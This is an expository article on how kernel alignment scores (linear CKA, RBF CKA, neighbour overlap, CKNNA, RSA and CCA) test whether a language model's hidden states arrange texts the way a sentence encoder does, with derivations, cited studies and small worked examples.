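# Kernel alignment and sentence-embedding comparison as tests of what a language model's hidden states represent

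## What is compared: hidden states, sentence embeddings and the claim under test

Large language models turn a text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, before they produce any output. Researchers want to know where in these vectors the meaning of the text is represented. A common way to find out is to take a second model, trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors, and check whether the language model's internal vectors arrange the same texts in the same way. Neuroscientists used this method first. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) reviews studies that compare brain regions with computational models by how each arranges a set of stimuli, such as images.

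### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The models in question are decoders: they predict each next token from the tokens before it, so a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. Within a layer, an attention step gathers information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, write the result for token $n$ after layer $l$ as

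$$x_n^l = x_n^{l-1} + a_n^l + f_n^l$$

where $a_n^l$ is the output of the attention step and $f_n^l$ the output of the feed-forward step. The vector $x_n^l$ is the *hidden state* of that token after that layer. Each layer adds to what was already there, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Meta's decoder Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each hidden state belongs to one token at one layer, and none belongs to the sentence as a whole, so a sentence of twenty tokens yields 1,600 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

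To get one vector per text, researchers can take the hidden state of a single token or average over all tokens. The last token is the natural choice in a decoder, because only its hidden state can draw on the entire text. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, used the last token for decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama. For BERT-type models, in which every token can draw on every other, they averaged over all tokens. Averaging is common with decoders too. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses it to compare English prompts with their translations, which break into different numbers of tokens. But in a decoder the average includes early tokens, whose hidden states reflect only the opening words. One remedy, which Zhang and colleagues include among their baselines, is to feed in the text twice and average over the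 second copy.

A researcher can also choose a token by its position in the prompt. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) studies how models learn a task from examples in the prompt, and it uses the hidden state at the colon just before each answer label.

### Sentence encoders and next-token predictors

A *sentence encoder* is a separate model trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors. The single vector it gives a whole text is a *sentence embedding*. Speed was an early reason for building such models. BERT, a language model from 2018, had to process two sentences together to judge how similar they were. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way would take about 50 million runs of the model, or about 65 hours. With one vector per sentence, compared by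 cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), the same search took about 5 seconds.

BGE M3 is a more recent encoder and a frequent choice for testing language models. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *M3-Embedding*, describe how it works. The encoder puts a special token at the start of the text, takes that token's final hidden state and scales it to length 1. The similarity $s$ of two texts is the inner product of their vectors. Training is contrastive: for a text $q$, the encoder must give a higher score to its true partner $p^*$ than to a set of other texts $P'$, and it does so by minimising

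$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{r \in P'} e^{\,[s(q,r) - s(q,p^*)]/\tau}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates high scores from low ones. The loss falls as partners move together and other texts move apart. Chen and colleagues began with 1.2 billion pairs in 194 languages, among them titles with the articles below them, instructions with their outputs, and sentences with their translations. They later added questions paired with passages that answer them. "Similar meaning" in BGE M3 is thus a fairly loose notion, nearer in many cases to relevance than to synonymy.

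Next-token training does not require hidden states to reflect what a sentence is about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one sentence that ends with a chief executive calling a merger "done" and another that ends with a surgeon calling a patient's procedure "done". Just before the last word, the same few continuations are likely in both sentences. Training rewards the model for predicting that word, so the two hidden states may end up close together even though the sentences are about different things.

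Hidden states of decoders seem to hold some sentence-level similarity, but one cannot assume it at any given token and layer. Zhang and colleagues cut long documents in two and tried to match each opening with its own continuation, using hidden states averaged over tokens. The match was good only in the earliest layers, then worsened quickly and recovered only in part. This test does not bear directly on the "done" example, which concerns a single token just before a prediction, and its main purpose was to show the merits of a different internal vector that the same researchers propose. Nikolaev and Padó found something similar when they compared human ratings of the similarity of sentence pairs with the distances between the models' vectors. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the correlation reached 0.43 at its best reported layer. RoBERTa large, a much smaller model of the BERT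 type, reached 0.58.

### The claim and its reference representation

These comparisons test claims that the hidden state at a particular token and range of layers represents the meaning of a particular text. A *stage* is a token position and range of layers where a particular step of processing is supposed to happen. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, for example, the step is encoding the input text, and the stage is the colon before the label in roughly the first 28 layers of Llama 3 70B.

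In machine learning, "represents" can mean very little. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define a representation as any function that assigns a vector to each input, so every hidden state represents every text. The claim under test is stronger than this, but how much stronger is often unclear. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that philosophers had done little work on the notion as language researchers use it, although it is central to the philosophy of cognitive science. The comparisons test whether the vectors at a stage are arranged as vectors that carry meaning would be, which is more than the thin definition requires but less than the full claim.

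A claim about "meaning" is testable only once the researcher names a *reference representation*, a set of vectors to compare with the hidden states, usually sentence embeddings of the same texts. If the reference is BGE M3, the claim becomes "at this token and these layers, the hidden states arrange these texts much as BGE M3 arranges them". This claim is falsifiable and much more modest than the original wording.

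Other references give "meaning" other senses. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which deals with single words, tests the hidden states at each layer against five of them. Two come from behavioural tasks, in which a cue word is followed by a forced choice or a free association. Two come from older language models, FastText and BERT, and the last is a consensus across models. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) derives its reference from a rule, scoring the similarity of two contexts by how many semantic classes they select in common. For example, a context calling for a small inanimate noun and one calling for a large inanimate noun share one class. It also builds a second reference from the next-token label alone, and measures how well the model's vectors agree with each. The second reference is useful because it corresponds to the "done" problem. Vectors that followed it closely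 would group contexts by what comes next, regardless of what the contexts were about.

### Why the coordinates cannot be compared

The claim cannot be tested by comparing a text's hidden state with its sentence embedding number by number, because the two can differ in length. A hidden state in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 numbers, while a BGE M3 embedding has 1,024, according to the model card published by BAAI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

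Equal widths would not help, because the axes of each space are arbitrary. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate all the hidden states of a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) and leave its output exactly as it was. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation or a reflection, so that $QQ^\top = I$. Treat hidden states as rows and replace each hidden state $x$ by $xQ$. To compensate, change every weight matrix that takes the hidden state as input from $W_{\text{in}}$ to $Q^\top W_{\text{in}}$. The rotation then cancels before the layer does anything else:

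$$(xQ)(Q^\top W_{\text{in}}) = xW_{\text{in}}$$

Each matrix whose output is added to the hidden state changes from $W_{\text{out}}$ to $W_{\text{out}}Q$, which puts the output back into the rotated frame. Between these steps the model normalises each vector by dividing it by its length, which rotation does not change. The matrix that produces the final predictions also gets a factor of $Q^\top$, and the predictions are unchanged.

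The proof covers models with this simple normalisation, called RMSNorm, which the Llama models use. Other models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of each vector's entries from every entry. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so rotating a vector before LayerNorm generally no longer gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which the theorem applies.

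Two copies of one model can therefore make the same predictions and still differ in all 8,192 coordinates of every hidden state. There is even less reason to expect separately trained models to share axes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, observe that when the random starting weights favour no direction, gradient descent favours no orientation either. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, mention an exception: word vectors whose designers tie an axis to a scale such as bright to dark, a meaning that rotation would destroy. The axes of ordinary hidden states and sentence embeddings have no such assigned meanings.

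### Comparing similarities instead

What a rotation leaves alone is the relation between texts. Suppose that text A praises a film, text B praises it in other words, and text C reports on the stock market. Give each a vector of two numbers in one model, and let another model hold the same vectors after a quarter turn:

| Text | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
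| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

In both models, the cosine similarity is 0.8 between A and B, −0.6 between A and C, and 0 between B and C. Comparing each text's vector in one model with its vector in the other doesn't reveal this shared structure, because that cosine similarity is 0 for all three texts.

A representation's *similarity matrix*, which some papers call a kernel or Gram matrix, contains the similarity between every pair of texts. Huh and colleagues define its entries as $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$, the inner product of the vectors that the representation $f$ gives to texts $x_i$ and $x_j$. For $n$ texts the matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whatever the width of the vectors. With 512 texts, a decoder of width 8,192 and an encoder of width 1,024 each give similarities for the same 130,816 pairs, so the two sets can be compared directly. Both models must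 receive the same texts, and the rows of both matrices must be in the same order.

Kornblith and colleagues present this step as their key insight for neural networks. They measure the similarity between examples within each representation, then compare the resulting structures. Neuroscientists had adopted similarity matrices because they remove the need to match the parts of two brains. Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain that a direct comparison would first require working out which neuron or patch of tissue in one brain corresponds to which in the other, and that this usually takes a separate experiment. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two matrices as wholes, while neighbour overlap depends only on whether each text has the same nearest neighbours in both.

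It is disputed whether a comparison should ignore stretching of the axes as well as rotation. One argument for ignoring it is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear change. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to scale. They also find that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions of variation, and therefore similar distances between examples. A score that ignored stretching would miss this agreement. Their argument is a good reason to keep the similarities as the model has them, at least by default.

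### Within one model and between models

Comparisons within one model are between layers or between tokens. These vectors have more in common than vectors from different models because all layers add to the same residual stream. This is also why Ashkboos and colleagues have to carry a rotation through the whole network once they introduce it. At a single layer, it even makes sense to compare coordinates directly. *LinguaMap* does this by computing the cosine similarity between the hidden states of an English prompt and its translation at each layer to see where the two diverge.

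Similarity matrices can also be used to compare hidden states within a single model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compares every layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available decoder, with every other layer. The layers fell into three blocks: the first three layers, the middle layers and the final layer. Similarity was high within blocks and low between them. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* compares the colon's hidden state at one layer with the label token's hidden state at the next, to test whether information moves from the colon to the label token.

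Hidden states from different models have no shared coordinate system. Brown and colleagues also compared Pythia-6.9B with smaller Pythia models and found that the early layers were much alike. But the middle layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not match those of any other Pythia model with at least a billion parameters, which was unexpected because performance in this family improves steadily with size. Brown and colleagues point to irregularities in that model's architecture. Testing hidden states against sentence embeddings always means comparing different models, and these models differ more than two Pythia models do, because a decoder and a sentence encoder are trained for different tasks. Most of the difficulties in interpreting the scores arise in comparisons of this kind.

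## How the two kernel alignment scores are computed

Papers on language models use "kernel alignment" for two different scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is computed from every pair of texts, and neighbour overlap only from each text's nearest neighbours. Part of the confusion comes from Huh and colleagues, who define a "kernel-alignment metric" as any measure of how similar two similarity matrices are. Both scores fit that definition, and Huh and colleagues use neighbour overlap in their main experiments. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* calls its score "mutual nearest-neighbor kernel alignment", but mostly shortens this to "kernel alignment" and writes KA in its formula, which is easy to mistake for CKA. The two scores are sensitive to different changes and have different chance levels, so a value of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing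 which formula produced it.

### Linear CKA step by step

A language model's hidden states for $n$ texts form a matrix $X$ with one row per text and $p_1$ columns. The sentence embeddings of the same texts, in the same order, form a matrix $Y$ with $p_2$ columns. For 512 texts, with hidden states from Llama 3 70B and embeddings from BGE M3, $X$ is 512 by 8,192 and $Y$ is 512 by 1,024. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA for comparing neural networks, compute it in four steps.

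The calculation starts by centring the columns of $X$ and $Y$, which means subtracting each column's average over the $n$ texts from its entries. Without this step, any component that all the vectors in a representation share would contribute to every similarity, and two unrelated representations could look alike merely because each has such a component.

Next come the similarity matrices,

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top,$$

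whose entries are inner products between pairs of texts. One can also build the matrices from the raw vectors and centre them afterwards, by multiplying on both sides with the centring matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. $HKH$ is the similarity matrix with its row and column means removed, and it equals the matrix that centred columns would have given.

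The third step measures how far the two centred matrices agree. The measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, put this more plainly. Write out each centred matrix as one long list of $n^2$ numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products and divide by $(n-1)^2$. A pair of texts raises the total if both representations rate it as more similar than average, or both as less similar. It lowers the total if they disagree.

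Statisticians designed HSIC as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With suitable non-linear kernels, a true value of zero implies independence. The linear version used here is weaker. It is zero whenever no column of $X$ correlates with any column of $Y$, so it can miss a non-linear relation between the two.

HSIC also depends on the units. Doubling every hidden state multiplies it by four. The last step removes this dependence by dividing by what each matrix scores against itself:

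$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)^{1/2}\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)^{1/2}}$$

The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel. For centred $X$ and $Y$, two equivalent forms remain:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two forms agree because moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change the trace, so $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y)$, which is the sum of the squared entries of $Y^\top X$. Each entry is, up to a constant factor, the covariance between one coordinate of the sentence embedding and one coordinate of the hidden state. Comparing all pairs of texts therefore gives the same number as comparing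 all pairs of coordinates.

The choice between the two forms depends on how much computation each needs. With 512 texts, $K$ has about 262,000 entries and $X^\top X$ about 67 million, so the form with traces needs less. With 100,000 texts, $K$ would have ten billion entries, and the form with norms is the better choice. Another option for large collections is to average HSIC over small batches, as Nguyen and colleagues do, using a debiased estimate so that the batch size does not affect the result.

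CKA lies between 0 and 1. It cannot be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares, and it reaches 1 only if one centred similarity matrix is a multiple of the other. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as essentially a measure of the angle between the two matrices, and it is the cosine of that angle when each centred matrix is treated as one long vector. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since the 1970s, and Tucker's congruence coefficient.

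### Rotation, scaling and stretching

CKA does not change when the vectors are rotated, which must be true of any comparison of hidden states with sentence embeddings. Replacing $X$ by $XQ$, with $Q$ orthogonal, gives the same similarity matrix, since $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. CKA also stays the same when all the vectors are scaled by the same factor, because of the normalisation, or shifted by the same amount, because of the centring.

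It does change when a single direction is stretched. If one coordinate of the hidden state becomes ten times larger, texts that differ in that coordinate move apart, and the similarity matrix changes. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons for keeping this sensitivity. They find similar distances across networks, and they have a mathematical argument that applies fully to language models.

The argument concerns canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which researchers had used on neural networks before CKA. CCA finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate most strongly across the texts. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. A common summary is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Because the weights can take any values, CCA gives the same answer after any invertible linear change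 to $X$ or $Y$, including stretching.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that every score with this property breaks down when the vectors are at least as long as the number of texts. If two matrices have $n$ rows, the same width and rank $n$, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, some invertible matrix turns one into the other. The score is therefore the same whichever one is used. With 512 texts, both matrices in the example above would normally fill all 511 dimensions that remain after centring, so every canonical correlation would be 1, as it would be for random numbers. CCA would need far more texts or shorter vectors here. A variant called SVCCA shortens the vectors by keeping only the leading principal components, the directions in which a representation varies most.

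CKA and CCA are nonetheless close relatives. Let $u_i$ be the $i$th principal component of $X$, written as a unit vector with one entry per text, and let $\lambda_i$ be the amount of variance it accounts for, up to a constant. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

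The mean squared canonical correlation is the sum of the same squared inner products without the weights, divided by the smaller of the two widths. So CCA counts a direction in which the texts barely differ as heavily as the one in which they differ most, whereas CKA weights each direction by its variance. This weighting makes CKA robust to noise in directions with little variance, but it also means that one very large component can dominate the score. Nguyen and colleagues show that in the extreme case CKA reduces to the squared alignment of the two representations' largest components.

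Kornblith and colleagues also tested the scores on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional image network, each trained from a different random start. For each layer of one copy, they picked the most similar layer of another copy and checked whether it was the corresponding one. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with five versions of CCA. Using HSIC without the final normalisation, it was correct 22.2% of the time.

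This large margin comes from convolutional networks. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformer encoders, which are much nearer to language models, every score did reasonably well, and a version of CCA was one of the two that did slightly better than the rest, though CCA missed differences of scale between the attention and feed-forward parts of the network. For language models, the theorem is therefore a better reason than the matching test to prefer CKA. The test also relies on a known right answer, which exists for the identical architectures it pairs but not for a decoder and a sentence encoder.

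### Related scores: RSA and the RBF kernel

Neuroscientists use a version of the same idea called representational similarity analysis (RSA). *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as a choice of two functions. An inner function computes a similarity matrix for each representation, and an outer function compares the $n(n-1)/2$ entries below the diagonal of each matrix. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the original proposal used the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values.

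RSA and CKA can differ in small ways that affect the result. CKA includes the diagonal, which compares each text with itself, while RSA omits it. CKA also subtracts the mean of every row and column, whereas an ordinary correlation subtracts one overall mean. When RSA uses the Spearman correlation, it also ignores any change that preserves the ranking of the pairs. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* treats a centred form of RSA as equivalent to CKA, so readers cannot tell from the names alone how different two results are.

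The choice of inner function also affects the score. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a change to the hidden states that leaves the similarity matrix unchanged also leaves the score unchanged. Cosine similarity, for instance, does not depend on vector length, so if a model gives some texts much longer hidden-state vectors than others, a score built on cosines will not reflect the difference, while one built on inner products will.

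CKA also works with kernels other than the inner product. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. If $\sigma$ is small, only close neighbours have a similarity noticeably above zero. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, which keeps the score indifferent to uniform scaling. In their layer-matching test, fractions of 0.4 and 0.8 did as well as the linear kernel, and 0.2 did worse, at 80.6%.

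The similarity between the wide-bandwidth and linear results is no accident. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, cite a theorem by Alvarez from 2022: as $\sigma$ grows, CKA with the RBF kernel tends to linear CKA. A short calculation makes this plausible. For large $\sigma$ the exponential is close to

$$1 - \frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \lVert x_j\rVert^2 - 2\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}{2\sigma^2}$$

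Centring removes the constant and the two terms that each depend on only one text. This leaves $\langle x_i, x_j\rangle/\sigma^2$, which is the linear kernel scaled by a factor that the normalisation cancels. An RBF score with a wide bandwidth is therefore not an independent check on a linear one.

A narrow bandwidth makes CKA depend more on near neighbours and less on long distances. Islam and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from each of two curves, a spiral known as the Swiss roll and an S-shape. Either curve can be bent into the other without tearing, so adjacent points stay adjacent, but the long distances differ greatly. CKA gave the pair a low score when the bandwidth was the median distance, but detected the match when the bandwidth was small. Neighbour overlap depends even more on near neighbours.

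### Neighbour overlap

For each text $i$, let $N_k^X(i)$ be the $k$ other texts whose hidden states are most similar to its own, and $N_k^Y(i)$ the $k$ other texts whose sentence embeddings are most similar to its own. Neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

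Huh and colleagues first scale every vector to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the nearest text is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. "Mutual" in their name for the score means that a text has the same neighbour in both representations, and the two texts need not be each other's neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which re-examines their experiments on much larger collections, illustrates this with $k=1$, where an item scores 1 if its nearest neighbour is the same in both representations.

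Each text's neighbour set has to exclude the text itself, which would otherwise rank first in both representations and add an automatic match to every comparison. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* excludes it by setting the diagonal of the cosine matrix to 0. This works as long as at least $k$ other texts have a positive cosine similarity with it, but setting the diagonal to minus infinity would be safer.

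By design, overlap ignores how similar the neighbours are and what order they come in, so {a, b, c} and {c, a, b} count as full agreement. Some papers instead report the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two sets rather than by $k$. For a single text, an overlap of $o$ corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of $o/(2-o)$, so having half the neighbours in common gives an overlap of 0.5 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. Huh and colleagues describe their score as intersection over union in a summary table, although their formula divides by $k$.

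The value of $k$ determines what counts as near, and studies use very different values. One recent example is *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compares hidden states across language models to find signs of false answers that carry over from one model to another.

| Study | $k$ | Number of items $n$ | $k/n$ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues, images and captions | 10 | 1,024 | 1.0% | cosine |
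| *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* | 64 | 512 | 12.5% | cosine |
| Deng and colleagues | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% | inner product |

In the in-context learning study, a text's neighbours are the nearest eighth of the collection. On a dataset with six classes, that is close to the size of a class, so agreement between neighbours could mean little more than agreement about which texts share a class. Deng and colleagues count a much smaller share of the collection as neighbours. The raw hidden states of two language models shared only 3% to 11% of these neighbours, which is still well above the chance level of about $k/n$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ texts.

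*Back into Plato's Cave* notes that overlap goes to 1 as $k$ approaches the collection size $n$, since every item is then a neighbour of every other. For the same $k$, a larger collection makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest of 10,000 texts are closer than the ten nearest of 1,000. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, measured overlap between pairs of models on up to 16,384 images. The median scores for $k=10$ and $k=100$ differed by no more than 4% when $k/n$ was the same. A paper therefore needs to report both $k$ and $n$ to specify the setting.

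The score also depends on how the vectors are prepared. Huh and colleagues cut off values above the 95th percentile before scaling each vector to length 1, because transformers produce a few extremely large values. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of this step on the BLOOMZ family of language models, using middle layers and subtracting the chance level. Larger language models shared more neighbours with vision models when the extreme values were cut off, but fewer when the vectors were only scaled to length 1.

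Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend towards agreement between models, and then switched to neighbour overlap. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, since a high score requires two models to agree even on how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but they made the switch after seeing the results, so the trend they report depends partly on their choice of score. That choice mattered a good deal between vision and language models, but hardly at all among 78 vision models, where most of the scores they tried ranked the pairs of models alike.

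Other evidence does not settle which score is better for text. Islam and colleagues ran CKA and several neighbour-based measures through the tests of the *ReSi* benchmark, one of which checks whether similarity falls as two layers of a model get further apart. The neighbour-based measures did better on images. CKA clearly came first on language, where the models were BERT and ALBERT, though a neighbour-based measure that Islam and colleagues had designed was not far behind. Both models are small by current standards, and neither is a decoder.

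### A hybrid: CKNNA

Huh and colleagues also define a score between the two, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA). It keeps the products that CKA adds up, but only for pairs that are neighbours in both representations:

$$A(K,L) = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}}$$

Here $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the centred similarity matrices. The weight $\alpha(i,j)$ is 1 if text $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of text $i$ in both representations, and 0 otherwise. Replacing every product by 1 makes $A(K,L)$ the number of shared neighbours, and dividing that by $nk$ gives neighbour overlap. As $k$ grows to cover the whole collection, CKNNA approaches CKA, except that the CKNNA formula leaves out the diagonal.

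Varying $k$ in this score shows whether two models agree only about each item's nearest neighbours or also about more distant items. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models this way, lowering $k$ from all 1,024 items, and the trend towards agreement became clearer as $k$ shrank. The growing agreement was mostly about near neighbours.

### One example through both scores

A small example shows how the two scores can differ. Four sentences each praise or criticise a film or a restaurant. Topic is +1 for the film and −1 for the restaurant, and sentiment is +1 for praise and −1 for criticism. The hidden state contains only the topic. The reference representation contains the topic and $w$ times the sentiment, where $w$ is a positive weight.

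| Sentence | Topic | Sentiment | Hidden state | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, praises the film | +1 | +1 | (1) | (1, $w$) |
| B, criticises the film | +1 | −1 | (1) | (1, $-w$) |
| C, praises the restaurant | −1 | +1 | (−1) | (−1, $w$) |
| D, criticises the restaurant | −1 | −1 | (−1) | (−1, $-w$) |

Every column adds up to zero, so the data are already centred. The form of CKA with norms needs three products. $X^\top X$ is the single number 4. $Y^\top X$ has the entries 4 and 0, with the zero arising because topic and sentiment are uncorrelated over the four sentences. $Y^\top Y$ has 4 and $4w^2$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

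$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{4^2 + 0^2}{4\,\sqrt{4^2 + (4w^2)^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+w^4}}$$

Neighbour overlap with $k=1$ compares each sentence's nearest neighbour in the hidden states with its nearest neighbour in the reference. In the hidden states, sentence A is nearest to B, which has the same topic. In the reference, A's cosine similarity is $(1-w^2)/(1+w^2)$ with B, the negative of that with C, and −1 with D. A's nearest neighbour in the reference is therefore B when $w$ is below 1 and C, the other sentence that praises something, when $w$ is above 1. The same holds for the other three sentences, so all four nearest neighbours in the reference switch when $w$ passes 1. The table also gives RSA computed with an ordinary correlation of inner products.

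| $w$ | CKA | Neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1.1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.28 |

CKA declines gradually as sentiment gains weight. Overlap stays at 1 until the neighbours change, then drops to 0. In a real collection, each text's overlap also jumps, but the overall score does not jump like this because different texts change neighbours at different points. Overlap also depends on $k$ here. With $k=3$, every sentence has the other three as neighbours, so the score is 1 whatever $w$ is.

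RSA turns negative at $w=2$ while CKA stays positive because only CKA includes the diagonal entries, which compare each sentence with itself. In CKA's sum of products, the four diagonal entries contribute 20 and the other twelve contribute −4. The diagonal usually matters less in larger collections, and the debiased form of CKA excludes it.

The row for $w=0.5$ shows that a hidden state can match a sentence encoder closely and still lack something that the encoder represents. The hidden state contains nothing about sentiment, so no classifier could tell from it whether a sentence praises or criticises. CKA is still 0.97 and the overlap is perfect, because sentiment, though present in the reference, contributes little to the distances there.

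Low scores can also mislead. At $w=2$ the hidden state and the reference both still encode the topic as accurately as before, but the reference now separates the sentences mainly by sentiment. CCA would give 1 for every $w$ above zero, because it finds the topic in both representations and ignores its weight. That makes CCA suitable for testing whether the reference contains what the hidden state contains, but not for testing whether the two arrange texts alike.

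Linear CKA can miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose the hidden state in the example held only the product of topic and sentiment, which is +1 for A and D and −1 for B and C. The reference would determine the hidden state completely, but $Y^\top X$ would contain only zeros, so linear CKA would be 0.

### When two spaces order all distances alike

CKA and overlap can also disagree when both representations contain exactly the same information and rank every pair of texts identically. Shi and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Start from a similarity matrix $K$ of unit-length vectors, no two of them identical, and replace every entry by

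$$K'_{ij} = e^{\,\beta (K_{ij} - 1)}$$

for some positive number $\beta$. The new matrix is a valid similarity matrix, meaning that some set of vectors has exactly these inner products. A squared distance $D$ in the old space becomes $2 - 2e^{-\beta D/2}$ in the new one. This function always increases with $D$, so if one pair of texts was closer together than another before, it still is. Every text keeps all its neighbours in the same order, and neighbour overlap is 1 for every $k$. RSA with the Spearman correlation is 1 too.

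CKA between the two spaces is close to 1 only if $\beta$ is small. As $\beta$ grows, all similarities between different texts shrink towards 0. In the limit all texts are nearly the same distance apart, and the original order survives only in minute differences. CKA then tends to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{n-1}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\bar K)^2}{\lVert \bar K\rVert_F^2}$$

where PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions in which the texts vary in the original space.

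In the reference from the four-sentence example, with $w=0.5$ and vectors of length 1, sentence A has similarities of 0.6, −0.6 and −1 with B, C and D. With $\beta=5$ these become about 0.135, 0.0003 and 0.00005. The order is the same, but CKA between the old and new versions is 0.79. Raising $\beta$ further can lower it only to 0.70 with four texts, but the limit would be about 0.10 with 512 texts that vary in effect along five directions. CKA would then show almost no agreement, although overlap would still be perfect because the order is unchanged.

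CKA guarantees that two representations have the same nearest neighbours only when it is exactly 1, because all distances then agree up to a common factor. Shi and colleagues show that, in large collections, independent random scatter in the distances divides CKA by about $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\varsigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the scatter and $\varsigma$ the overall spread of the distances. Scatter a fifth as large as the spread lowers CKA by only about 2%, but it can still change many of the nearest neighbours, because the tenth and eleventh nearest texts are often almost equally far away.

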